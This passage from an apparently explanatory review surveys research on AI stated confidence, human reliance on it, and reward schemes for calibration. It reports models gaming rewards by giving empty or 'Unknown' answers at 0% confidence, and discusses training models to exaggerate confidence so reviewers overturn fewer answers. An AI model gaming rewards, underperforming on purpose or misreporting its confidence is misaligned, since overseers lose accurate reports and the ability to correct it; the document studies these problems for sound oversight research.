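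Sun and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people answered questions, saw the answer of one of the three most accurate models, and could then revise their own. Some also saw the model's stated confidence. Seeing the model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Adding the stated confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy, but it did make people more overconfident. The amount by which they overestimated their own accuracy grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the confidence.

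The problem came mainly from answers the model gave with 80% to 90% confidence. These answers didn't make people more accurate, but they raised people's overconfidence by 13 points when people saw only the answer and by 16 when they also saw the model's confidence. According to the fitted line for GPT-4o, an answer stated with 85% confidence is right only about 41% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, that is a reason to lean toward the opposite answer, though hardly anyone would interpret "85%" that way.

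Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found that displaying an AI's confidence had mixed effects in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023). They had 135 people sort 192 distorted photographs into categories, first alone and then with help from one of three image classifiers. Some people saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw every category, shaded according to the classifier's confidence in it.

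The shading raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier but lowered them by 23% with the least accurate one. It made people switch to another answer less often in the first case and more often in the second. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues point out that the least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its confidence may have misled people, but they can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The shading also revealed the classifier's second and third choices, which could have affected the results too.

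Everyone in that experiment learned the right answer after each photograph, but even 192 rounds of feedback weren't enough to protect them from a misleading confidence display.

### A puzzle experiment with helpful and misleading labels

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested misleading confidence more directly in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered alone, then saw a supposed AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right on about 26%.

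The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with what the researchers call calibrated confidence, but by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated confidence.

The researchers use "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to describe the eight puzzles where the label was high and the AI was right, or the label was low and the AI was wrong. On seven others, the label was high when the AI was wrong and low when it was right, and on the remaining five it was medium. Calibration usually describes many answers taken together, and a well-calibrated adviser would sometimes be wrong at high confidence. They varied something closer to discrimination, since high confidence went with right answers in one set of puzzles and with wrong answers in the other.

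Everyone saw both sets of puzzles mixed together. The label was helpful on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, which made it almost worthless overall. The best policy was to ignore it, but people still let it influence them. On Fregosi and colleagues' index of rejecting right advice, they scored 6.29 when the label was misleading and 0.54 when it was helpful. On a similar index of following wrong advice, the scores were 0.46 and 0.14.

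The experiment is strong evidence that people act on confidence labels, but it doesn't measure how much they would gain from an AI with good labels. They might gain more than 20 points if they learned that the labels were reliable. The result also depends on the particular puzzles, because everyone saw them in the same order and each puzzle always had the same label.

People also rated the advice as more useful when its confidence label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Ratings differed much less between helpful labels (2.21) and misleading ones (2.09). A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have more reason to make a model sound confident than to make its stated confidence informative.

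### Do people reject confident accusations?

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, report an apparently opposite result. They had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. A fictitious AI gave its verdict on a slider from −50 (most confident it was a lie) to +50 (most confident it was true), and people answered on the same slider. The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

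The more confident the AI was, the further people's answers were from its verdict, especially when it called a statement a lie. On average, people moved 19 points toward "true" when the AI's verdict was "lie", and 5 points toward "lie" when its verdict was "true". Loconte and colleagues conclude that people are averse to confident verdicts. They point to the theory that people assume honesty by default, and to the social consequences of a false accusation. People who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies also tended to depart further from its verdicts (correlation of 0.34).

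However, distance from the AI's verdict is a poor measure of rejection. Suppose people's own opinion is 0, the midpoint of the scale, and they give the AI's verdict half the weight. If the verdict is −10, they answer −5, which is 5 points away. If it is −40, they answer −20, which is 20 points away. They have moved four times as far toward the more confident verdict, yet by this measure they have rejected it more. Any fixed weight below 1 produces the same pattern.

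The published averages fit this explanation. The AI's verdicts were on average about 25 points from the middle. If people's answers were a weighted average of the AI's verdict and their own opinion, they gave the accurate AI a weight of about 0.6 and the inaccurate one about 0.4. Their own opinions would have leaned 12 to 18 points toward "true", which fits the theory that people assume others are honest. This calculation also assumes that people's own opinions were unrelated to the AI's verdicts, which is roughly right if people were close to chance at spotting lies.

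On this reading, confidence didn't discourage people from using the AI, but they still used it badly. The accurate AI should have received nearly all of the weight, but people gave it 0.6, not much more than they gave an AI that was barely better than chance. These two weights resemble a mild equality bias, although slow learning could also explain them. People who saw the accurate AI's verdicts were considerably worse at separating true statements from lies than the AI alone, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.90.

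The AI's confidence also couldn't help people spot its errors. The researchers had assigned it at random, so low-confidence verdicts were right as often as high-confidence ones. People would have done best with the accurate AI by following every verdict, whatever confidence the slider showed, but they had no obvious way of knowing that.

### When a percentage informs and when it only persuades

A model's stated confidence can inform readers if it varies with the model's accuracy and if they know how accurate the model is at each level. Suppose GPT-4o answers one of Sun and colleagues' yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence, and a reader with independent evidence is 65% sure of the opposite. If the reader takes the 90% at face value, the two figures combine to an 83% chance that the model is right, so the reader accepts its answer. But only about 54% of GPT-4o's answers at that level are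 right. With 54% in place of 90%, the combined chance is 39%, so the reader should keep their own answer.

Readers could discover an error this large quickly by checking ten answers stated at 90% confidence. About nine should be right if the figure is accurate, but only five or six if the true rate is 54%. Smaller errors take much longer to notice. Readers would need to check about 75 answers stated at 80% confidence to tell whether the true rate is 80% or 70%.

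People in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to use an AI's confidence when they got feedback. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' participants also got feedback, but the confidence display still hurt their performance with the worst classifier. It might be better to show readers the model's record directly, for example by adding that 54% of past answers at this confidence level were right, though none of these experiments tested that. A record can't help if the model states nearly the same confidence for everything. In that case, the developer has to change the model, for instance by rewarding it for informative confidence during training.

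Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a low percentage also does little to help readers who can't find a better answer. Reviewers at work usually have more options than the study's participants did, such as looking the answer up or passing the item to a specialist. It may even be better not to show reviewers the figure. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers caught fewer of the AI's errors when they saw its verdict with a low confidence figure, but using the same figures to route sentences to unassisted people raised the combined accuracy.

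## Rewards that train a model to report its uncertainty

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions many times and becomes more likely to repeat responses that earned a high reward. In the usual version, a program checks each answer against a known solution and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know" favours guessing. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ on average, which is more than 0 even for a 1-in-365 guess at someone's birthday. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model that adds "99% sure" to every answer earns as much as one that gives the same answers but reports its doubts.

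Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The tests that developers use to compare models create the same incentive. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable model that doesn't. (A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.)

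### A penalty with an announced threshold

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering at the 75% threshold and loses 1 point by answering at the 90% threshold.

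Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that developers should build it into established tests rather than separate ones that few people look at. One model can adapt to any penalty it is told about, but no single model can do best under every hidden penalty, because the best policy depends on the penalty. A tester can check whether a model adapts by asking the same questions at several thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

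For an overseer, this resembles confidence-based routing, with the model itself sending uncertain items to a human reviewer. But the reviewer learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold, and needs the actual probability to combine the model's opinion with their own.

### Rewarding an accurate percentage

A proper scoring rule is a score that is best in expectation when the stated probability is the one believed. The Brier score is one example. To use it as a reward, developers put a minus sign in front, so that an answer with stated confidence $q$ earns $-(q-1)^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. The proof that it is proper takes two lines:

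$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expected reward} &= -p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2\\
&= -(q-p)^2-p(1-p)
\end{aligned}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the term before it is largest when $q = p$. So whatever answer the model gives, it does best to state its true chance of being right.

The model can exploit this reward because it also chooses the answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, an honest report earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.16 when $p$ is 80%. A model asked for the capital of Australia could instead give the useless answer "banana" with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0% and earn 0, the highest reward available.

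*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer. The expected reward for an honest report is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the chance that it is right.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here. It gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With the correctness reward added, an honest report at $p = 0.5$ earns an expected $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, which is worse than a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The table gives the expected reward for honest reports. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0 in every column.

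| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. At any stated confidence $q$, the calibration penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong answer by more than the reward for correctness. For the Brier score this difference is $1-2q$, which never exceeds 1. For the log score it is $\ln((1-q)/q)$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so no fixed correctness reward is large enough. Doubling the Brier term also breaks the condition, and the model then scores higher by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

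The combined reward and the threshold penalty turn out to be closely related. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that any reward that makes honesty optimal and never favours a wrong answer is a weighted sum of threshold penalties, apart from constant offsets. For the combined Brier reward, the weight on threshold $t$ works out as $2(1-t)$. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold at random with these weights, and the model answers if its stated confidence $q$ is above the threshold. Its expected score is then

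$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{if right,}\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{if wrong,}$$

which is exactly the combined reward. A model trained on it is in effect preparing for every threshold at once, with more weight on the low ones.

An overseer may prefer other weights, because routing lets confident errors through unchecked. Tan and colleagues constructed a range of rewards that all make honesty optimal but differ in how much they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence. In training, the rewards that were harsher on overconfidence generally produced less overconfident models. However, one of the harshest lowered accuracy on the easier questions in a set of difficult maths problems to 33%, compared with 51% under the combined Brier reward.

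### When models give up on purpose

Damani and colleagues saw this loophole in practice when they further trained a model, which they had already trained for accuracy, on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

The evidence on combining the log score with a correctness reward is more mixed. In one experiment, the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer at 0% confidence. The model trained with the log score gave such an answer almost every time, while the model trained with the Brier score made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs, the log-score model was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the Brier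 version. The researchers saw no sign that the log-score model was giving up on real answers there.

Tan and colleagues did see it. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two paragraphs at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
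| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, including on questions it could have answered, which an overseer may mistake for honesty. With the log score, it lost about two-thirds of its right answers even on the easy questions.

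The problem is easier to see in some datasets than in others. On one collection of maths problems, the log score lowered accuracy on easy questions only from 95.4% to 93.9%, and on another it lowered accuracy to zero. The two HotpotQA results may differ because of model size. They may also differ because Damani and colleagues trained on questions with missing paragraphs but reported accuracy on questions with all the evidence present, where giving up is less often the better strategy. A developer who checks only average accuracy on easy questions could miss that a model has stopped trying on hard ones.

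### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the paragraphs that contained the answer. The model had to reason, answer, write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, and state a confidence between 0 and 1. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and maths. In a separate run, they trained on 15,000 maths problems and tested on maths and five other question sets.

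Their calibration error, given here in percentage points, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers when answers are grouped by that confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, same domain | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy, other domains | Calibration error | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (tested on HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
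| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 49 | 0.52 |
| Maths, combined reward | 72.7% | 10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 25 | 0.60 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy in the training domain and made the model's stated confidence far more accurate. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse in other domains, which supports Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing, but it improved calibration in the training domain. This happened because the model nearly always stated a confidence above 90%, and its accuracy rose closer to that level. Its confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

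Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect. The model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 37 points on HotpotQA, which fell only to 34 when it wrote the same analysis of its doubts. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 9 points even when it skipped the analysis.

The benefit carried over only partly to new domains. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 21 points, which is large for a reviewer who wants to take an "80%" at face value. The gap also varied widely. The HotpotQA-trained model was off by only 6 points on a set of trivia questions, but by 34 on a set of obscure facts, of which it got 12% right. Reviewers most need a warning when the material is unfamiliar and difficult. The model could also contradict itself. When the researchers repeatedly asked it the same question from outside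 its training domain, its confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100%.

The method also worked on two other models, though less well on Qwen3-8B, the newer one. With OLMo-2-7B, calibration error on HotpotQA was 9 points, compared with 38 for training on correctness alone. With Qwen3-8B, it was 23 points, compared with 36. All of these models are small by current standards.

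Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a single threshold, giving half a point for "I don't know". Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 31 points. The comparison is a bit unfair, since they tested this model by forbidding it to abstain and asking for a percentage, which it had never been trained to give. Still, the result suggests that a model doesn't learn a fine scale of confidence from training at one threshold.

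### Training the confidence but not the answer

Another way to close the loophole is to stop the confidence reward from influencing the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first and treated that answer as fixed. They then used the log score to reward only the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. This training changes only how the model reports its confidence, so it gives the model no incentive to answer badly, and the log score is safe to use even without a reward for correctness.

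They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Its calibration error fell from 35 to 2 points and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A separate classifier that used the model's internal state was just as well calibrated but had a lower AUC, 0.82.

Transfer was again uneven. On medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 45 to 11 points and AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, calibration error didn't improve (28 points before, 29 after), though AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The trained model's percentages on those questions were therefore as misleading as before, but they separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, which would have helped a developer who rescaled them.

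Damani and colleagues tried a version of this approach with the Brier score. The model kept its accuracy and had a calibration error of 8 points on HotpotQA, but its AUC was only 0.53. They suggest that training the answer and the confidence together may improve both. The two studies used different models, questions and scores, so we can't tell from them which approach is better.

### Confidence that stays near the top of the scale

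A model can only learn from the confidence figures it produces. If it states 95% in nearly every attempt, it rarely tries 30% and so has little chance to learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this pattern in three recent open models, which stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. They also prove that training pushes a model toward a given figure in proportion to how often the model already states it.

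The bunching persisted after training with the combined reward. The trained model's accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of maths problems, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a preparatory stage in which the model imitates examples with varied confidence. The model first answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for every target, so that low targets are no longer rare. The model imitates the confidence in all of these examples, but the reasoning only in those with right answers.

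They tested this stage with five reward methods on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results for the combined reward after training on maths.

| Training | Calibration error, maths | AUC | Calibration error, other domains | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34 | 0.72 | 47 | 0.66 |
| Preparatory stage only | 14 | 0.80 | 25 | 0.61 |
| Combined reward only | 14 | 0.82 | 31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 9 | 0.86 | 18 | 0.71 |

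Both measures improved for all five methods, in the training domain and in new ones, and average accuracy rose slightly. But the gain in AUC outside maths was small, from 0.69 to 0.71 for the combined reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak discrimination of existing methods to the bunching, and in one training run they found AUC didn't rise at all. In their own comparison, however, the combined reward alone raised AUC on maths from 0.72 to 0.82.

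They also compared ways of stating confidence. With the preparatory stage and the combined reward, a model that could only say "low", "medium" or "high" had an AUC of 0.80 on maths, compared with 0.86 for a model that could state any whole percentage. A coarse scale may be easier to read, but it conveys less information.

Other researchers avoid the bunching by not having the model write a number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes CREDO, a method that reads confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to a dedicated pair of tokens. This reading can take any value, and developers can train it directly without waiting for the model to try different figures. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses a small separate network that predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer is right. The network is trained on the same attempts the model learns from.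 Neither approach makes the model's own sentences reflect its uncertainty more honestly, so a chatbot user would benefit only if the developer displayed the figure.

*CALIBER* (2026) separates two questions that get mixed up when a model reports only one percentage. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and the target is the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the target is the outcome of that attempt. A manager could use the first estimate to decide which tasks to give to a person, and a reviewer could use the second to decide which answers to check. Both uses are suggestions that would still need testing with reviewers.

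### What the laboratories report

It is hard to tell how far these methods have influenced the leading commercial models. System cards, the reports that laboratories publish about new models, can show whether a model abstains when it should. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as the threshold penalty does at $t = 50\%$, only about half of the additional answers were right.

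Results of this kind are useful, but they don't show a reviewer how often the model is right when it reports 80% confidence. One comparison between two models also can't show an industry-wide trend. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarizes work by Kalai and colleagues, notes that confident falsehoods are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Accepting more abstentions in return for fewer errors is partly a commercial decision for a laboratory, since users may dislike a model that often declines to answer.

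### Answers that nobody can check

All of these rewards require someone or something to decide whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers, because mistakes by the checking program can make training unstable. Overseers mostly need help with material that has no answer key, such as a legal argument, a research plan or an agent's explanation of what it did.

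Developers could have another model grade such work, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest as an extension. But a proper scoring rule would then reward the model for predicting the grader's verdict rather than whether its answer is correct. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer and also 20% of the wrong ones. The model would score best by stating 92% confidence on questions it gets right 90% of the time, and 28% on questions it gets right 10% of the time. Its stated confidence would therefore be most inflated on the hardest questions, and the inflation would be worse for wrong answers that sound convincing.

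The alternative is to train on checkable questions and hope that the training carries over to others. The results so far give some grounds for hope, since confidence usually became more informative on new kinds of questions. But researchers could only measure this on questions with known answers, and even there the typical error was around 20 points. Judging whether an AI agent is being deceptive is much further removed from trivia, and Xu and colleagues found confidence hardly better than chance on that task. A developer would need a sample of real cases, carefully checked by experts, to find out whether the confidence is still informative.

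### Well calibrated but uninformative

Training can improve calibration without making confidence more useful for finding errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the preparatory stage alone made the model less confident in general, which nearly halved its calibration error outside maths, from 47 to 25 points. But its AUC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

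A model can be well calibrated by coincidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone, its stated confidence was off by only 9 points on common-sense questions, because it stated very high confidence in every answer and about 90% of them were right. It also stated very high confidence on question sets where it was usually wrong.

Two models with similar calibration errors can differ in how much they help a reviewer who overrides low-confidence answers. The model trained on HotpotQA with the combined reward was right 62% of the time, with an AUC of 0.69. The model Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on TriviaQA was right 63% of the time, with an AUC of 0.86. Both had calibration errors of 2 or 3 points. By Li and Steyvers's formula, a reviewer who is right on 60% of all items, whatever the model's confidence, could reach about 68% accuracy with the first model and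 75% with the second. A developer who reported only calibration error would hide this difference. The two models answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't rank the training methods.

### One figure for a long task

A reviewer learns little about where to look from a single percentage for a whole task. Suppose an agent carries out 20 steps and reports a 67% chance that the result is right. Every step might be 98% reliable, since $0.98^{20}$ is about 0.67, or 19 steps might be certain and one might be a guess with a 67% chance of being right. The report is perfectly calibrated either way, but the reviewer would have to check every step in the first case and only the guess in the second.

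The rewards described here can't easily produce the more detailed report. If training reveals only whether the whole task succeeded, the developer can't score the model's confidence in individual steps. Tan and colleagues restrict their theory to single answers that are entirely right or wrong, and none of these experiments tested an agent's confidence in its individual actions. *RL-ARC* (2026) bases rewards on the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end, but to improve calibration, not to show a reviewer which step is weak.

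The closest result comes from Bani-Harouni and colleagues, who also trained a model on questions with several right answers and had it state its confidence in each answer. Average calibration error per answer fell from 53 to 8 points, and AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.69. A grader could check each of these answers separately. Many steps in an agent's work can also be checked separately, for example whether a quotation appears in the source or a piece of code passes its tests. Steps such as deciding which sources to read or which risks to ignore are harder to score, and an error there can undermine all the later work.

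## Calibrated to the truth or adjusted to the reviewer

Proper scoring rules reward a model for reporting its actual probability estimate. But an overseer cares about the decision that the reviewer and the model reach together, and that decision can be worse if the reviewer weighs the two opinions badly, even when the model's report is honest. A developer could compensate by training the model to report a different number.

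Suppose the reviewer has 0.3 times the model's sensitivity and adds the two $z$ values with equal weight, as in the confidence-sharing model. The best rule would multiply the model's $z$ by $1/0.3$, or about 3.3, before adding. If the reviewer doesn't do this, the model can do it first and report the larger value. When items of every difficulty are equally common, a calibrated report is $\Phi(z)$, so a belief of 84% corresponds to a $z$ of 1. The model would then report $\Phi(3.33)$, or about 99.96%. A model with 0.3 times its reviewer's sensitivity should instead understate, and report its 84% as about 62%. (If all items are equally hard, calibrated log-odds already include each party's ability, and neither distortion is needed.)

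In the earlier example with this gap in sensitivity, the model alone is right 90% of the time and the reviewer alone 65%. The table shows what would happen on 1,000 such items if the two made errors independently.

| | Calibrated reports | Reports scaled up 3.3 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's errors that the reviewer corrects (of 100) | 47 | 25 |
| Model's right answers that the reviewer overturns (of 900) | 67 | 15 |
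| Share of disagreements that the reviewer wins | 30% | 10% |
| Joint accuracy | 88.1% | 91.0% |

Training the model for joint accuracy would therefore reward the exaggeration, which also shifts most of the remaining control to the model. The whole gain in accuracy comes from right answers that the reviewer no longer overturns. The reviewer catches only about half as many errors as before, so calibrated reports are better if catching an error is worth more than about 2.3 times as much as keeping a right answer.

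Exaggeration can also help real people. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, fitted a statistical model of how people respond to advice. They used it to find the change in stated confidence that would most improve people's final answers, without changing which answer the AI recommended. That change was to exaggerate confidence strongly, even when the advice was close to undecided. New participants then dated paintings, identified cities, detected sarcasm and guessed incomes, using advice that showed either the original or the exaggerated confidence. In a British sample that did the first two tasks, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and the gain was also significant in the British and American data combined (p = 0.009).

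The experiment's conditions favored exaggerating the AI's confidence. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was more accurate than people on all four tasks (90% against 64% on the paintings). Participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the confidence was inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their adjusted AI can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

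### When a calibrated number is hard to use

Calibration has another weakness, unrelated to how much weight the reviewer gives the model. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that even with a perfectly calibrated AI, a sensible person can be unable to make the best decisions. A sensible person here is someone who, if they say yes at one pair of confidence levels, would also say yes if both their own confidence and the AI's were higher.

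A made-up example shows how this can happen. A reviewer and a model check claims, and the four combinations in the table are equally common. Each cell gives the share of claims that are accurate.

| | Model reports 40% "accurate" | Model reports 60% "accurate" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer leans "inaccurate" | 10% | 80% |
| Reviewer leans "accurate" | 70% | 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the claims in the left column and 60% of those in the right are accurate. The reviewer's hunches are slightly informative too. But when both lean toward "accurate", the claim is usually false, perhaps because these claims are plausible-sounding popular myths. The best rule is to answer "accurate" when the two disagree and "inaccurate" when they agree, which would be right 75% of the time. No sensible reviewer would follow it, because it means rejecting a claim because both judgments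 favor it. The best sensible rule is right 70% of the time.

The condition that rules out such cases is human-alignment. It requires that the chance of a "yes" never falls when the person's confidence $h$ and the AI's confidence $b$ both rise or stay the same:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{yes} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

If this condition always holds, some sensible rule is the best possible rule. If the violations are no larger than $\alpha$, the best sensible rule is at most $2.5\alpha$ less accurate than the best possible rule, so violations of 2 percentage points lower accuracy by at most 5 points.

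Developers can achieve human-alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model would report 10% or 80% when the reviewer leans toward "inaccurate", and 70% or 40% otherwise. The reviewer could then reach 75% accuracy by following the model. These reports are adjusted to the reviewer but still true, unlike the exaggerated 99.96%. However, the system needs the reviewer's confidence as an input before it reports its own.

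Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the predicted pattern in data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected on the same four tasks. The city task, which had the fewest violations of alignment, was the only one where people who had seen the AI's confidence outperformed the AI alone. That fits the theory but can't establish it, because there were only four tasks and they differ in many other ways.

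*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) later reported a better test. In the study, 703 participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could revise their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was the less likely color, those in the well-aligned groups ended up with the better color at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group.

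That difference probably overstates the effect of alignment, because the groups also saw different evidence. The fairest comparison is between the poorly aligned group and another group that saw cards biased in the same way, but with the AI's confidence recalibrated to improve alignment. The group with the recalibrated AI chose the better color only about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when people's first guess had been good and weak when it had been bad. Recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, so a more thorough version might help more.

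Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn. A reviewer with 4 levels of confidence working with an AI that has 13 must learn about 52 combinations separately. Under alignment, the reviewer needs to find only one cut-off in the AI's confidence for each of their own 4 levels. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that this reduces the total shortfall from the best decisions during learning. In data from the earlier studies, algorithms that assumed cut-offs learned faster in every group and task except income prediction, even though alignment was imperfect. These algorithms saw the right answer after every case, so the result doesn't show how quickly people would learn.

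Human-alignment doesn't solve the weighting problem from the start of this section. In that example, the chance of "yes" already rises with both parties' confidence, so the calibrated reports are perfectly aligned. The best sensible rule exists, but a reviewer who adds the two signals with equal weight doesn't use it. Multicalibration could even make this reviewer's decisions worse, because the model's report would already account for the reviewer's opinion and the reviewer would then count it again. Joint accuracy in the example would fall from 88.1% to about 86%.

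Differences among reviewers are a further difficulty. Gao et al. (2026), in *Fair Decision Utility in Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that neither calibration nor human-alignment guarantees equal benefit to groups whose judgment differs in quality. They add a condition called inter-group-alignment and propose a version of multicalibration that satisfies both inter-group-alignment and human-alignment. In experiments on four tasks, this method made the benefits more equal without lowering the overall benefit.

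Deliberate exaggeration causes a more basic problem when reviewers differ. If the model's belief is 84%, it would need to show 99.96% to a reviewer with 0.3 times its sensitivity and about 95% to one with 0.6 times. Two colleagues comparing notes on the same answer would find that the model had reported different confidence to each.

### Training with a listener

Other researchers adjust the wording of an answer so that readers believe it to the right degree. In 2024, two groups did this by including a listener in training.

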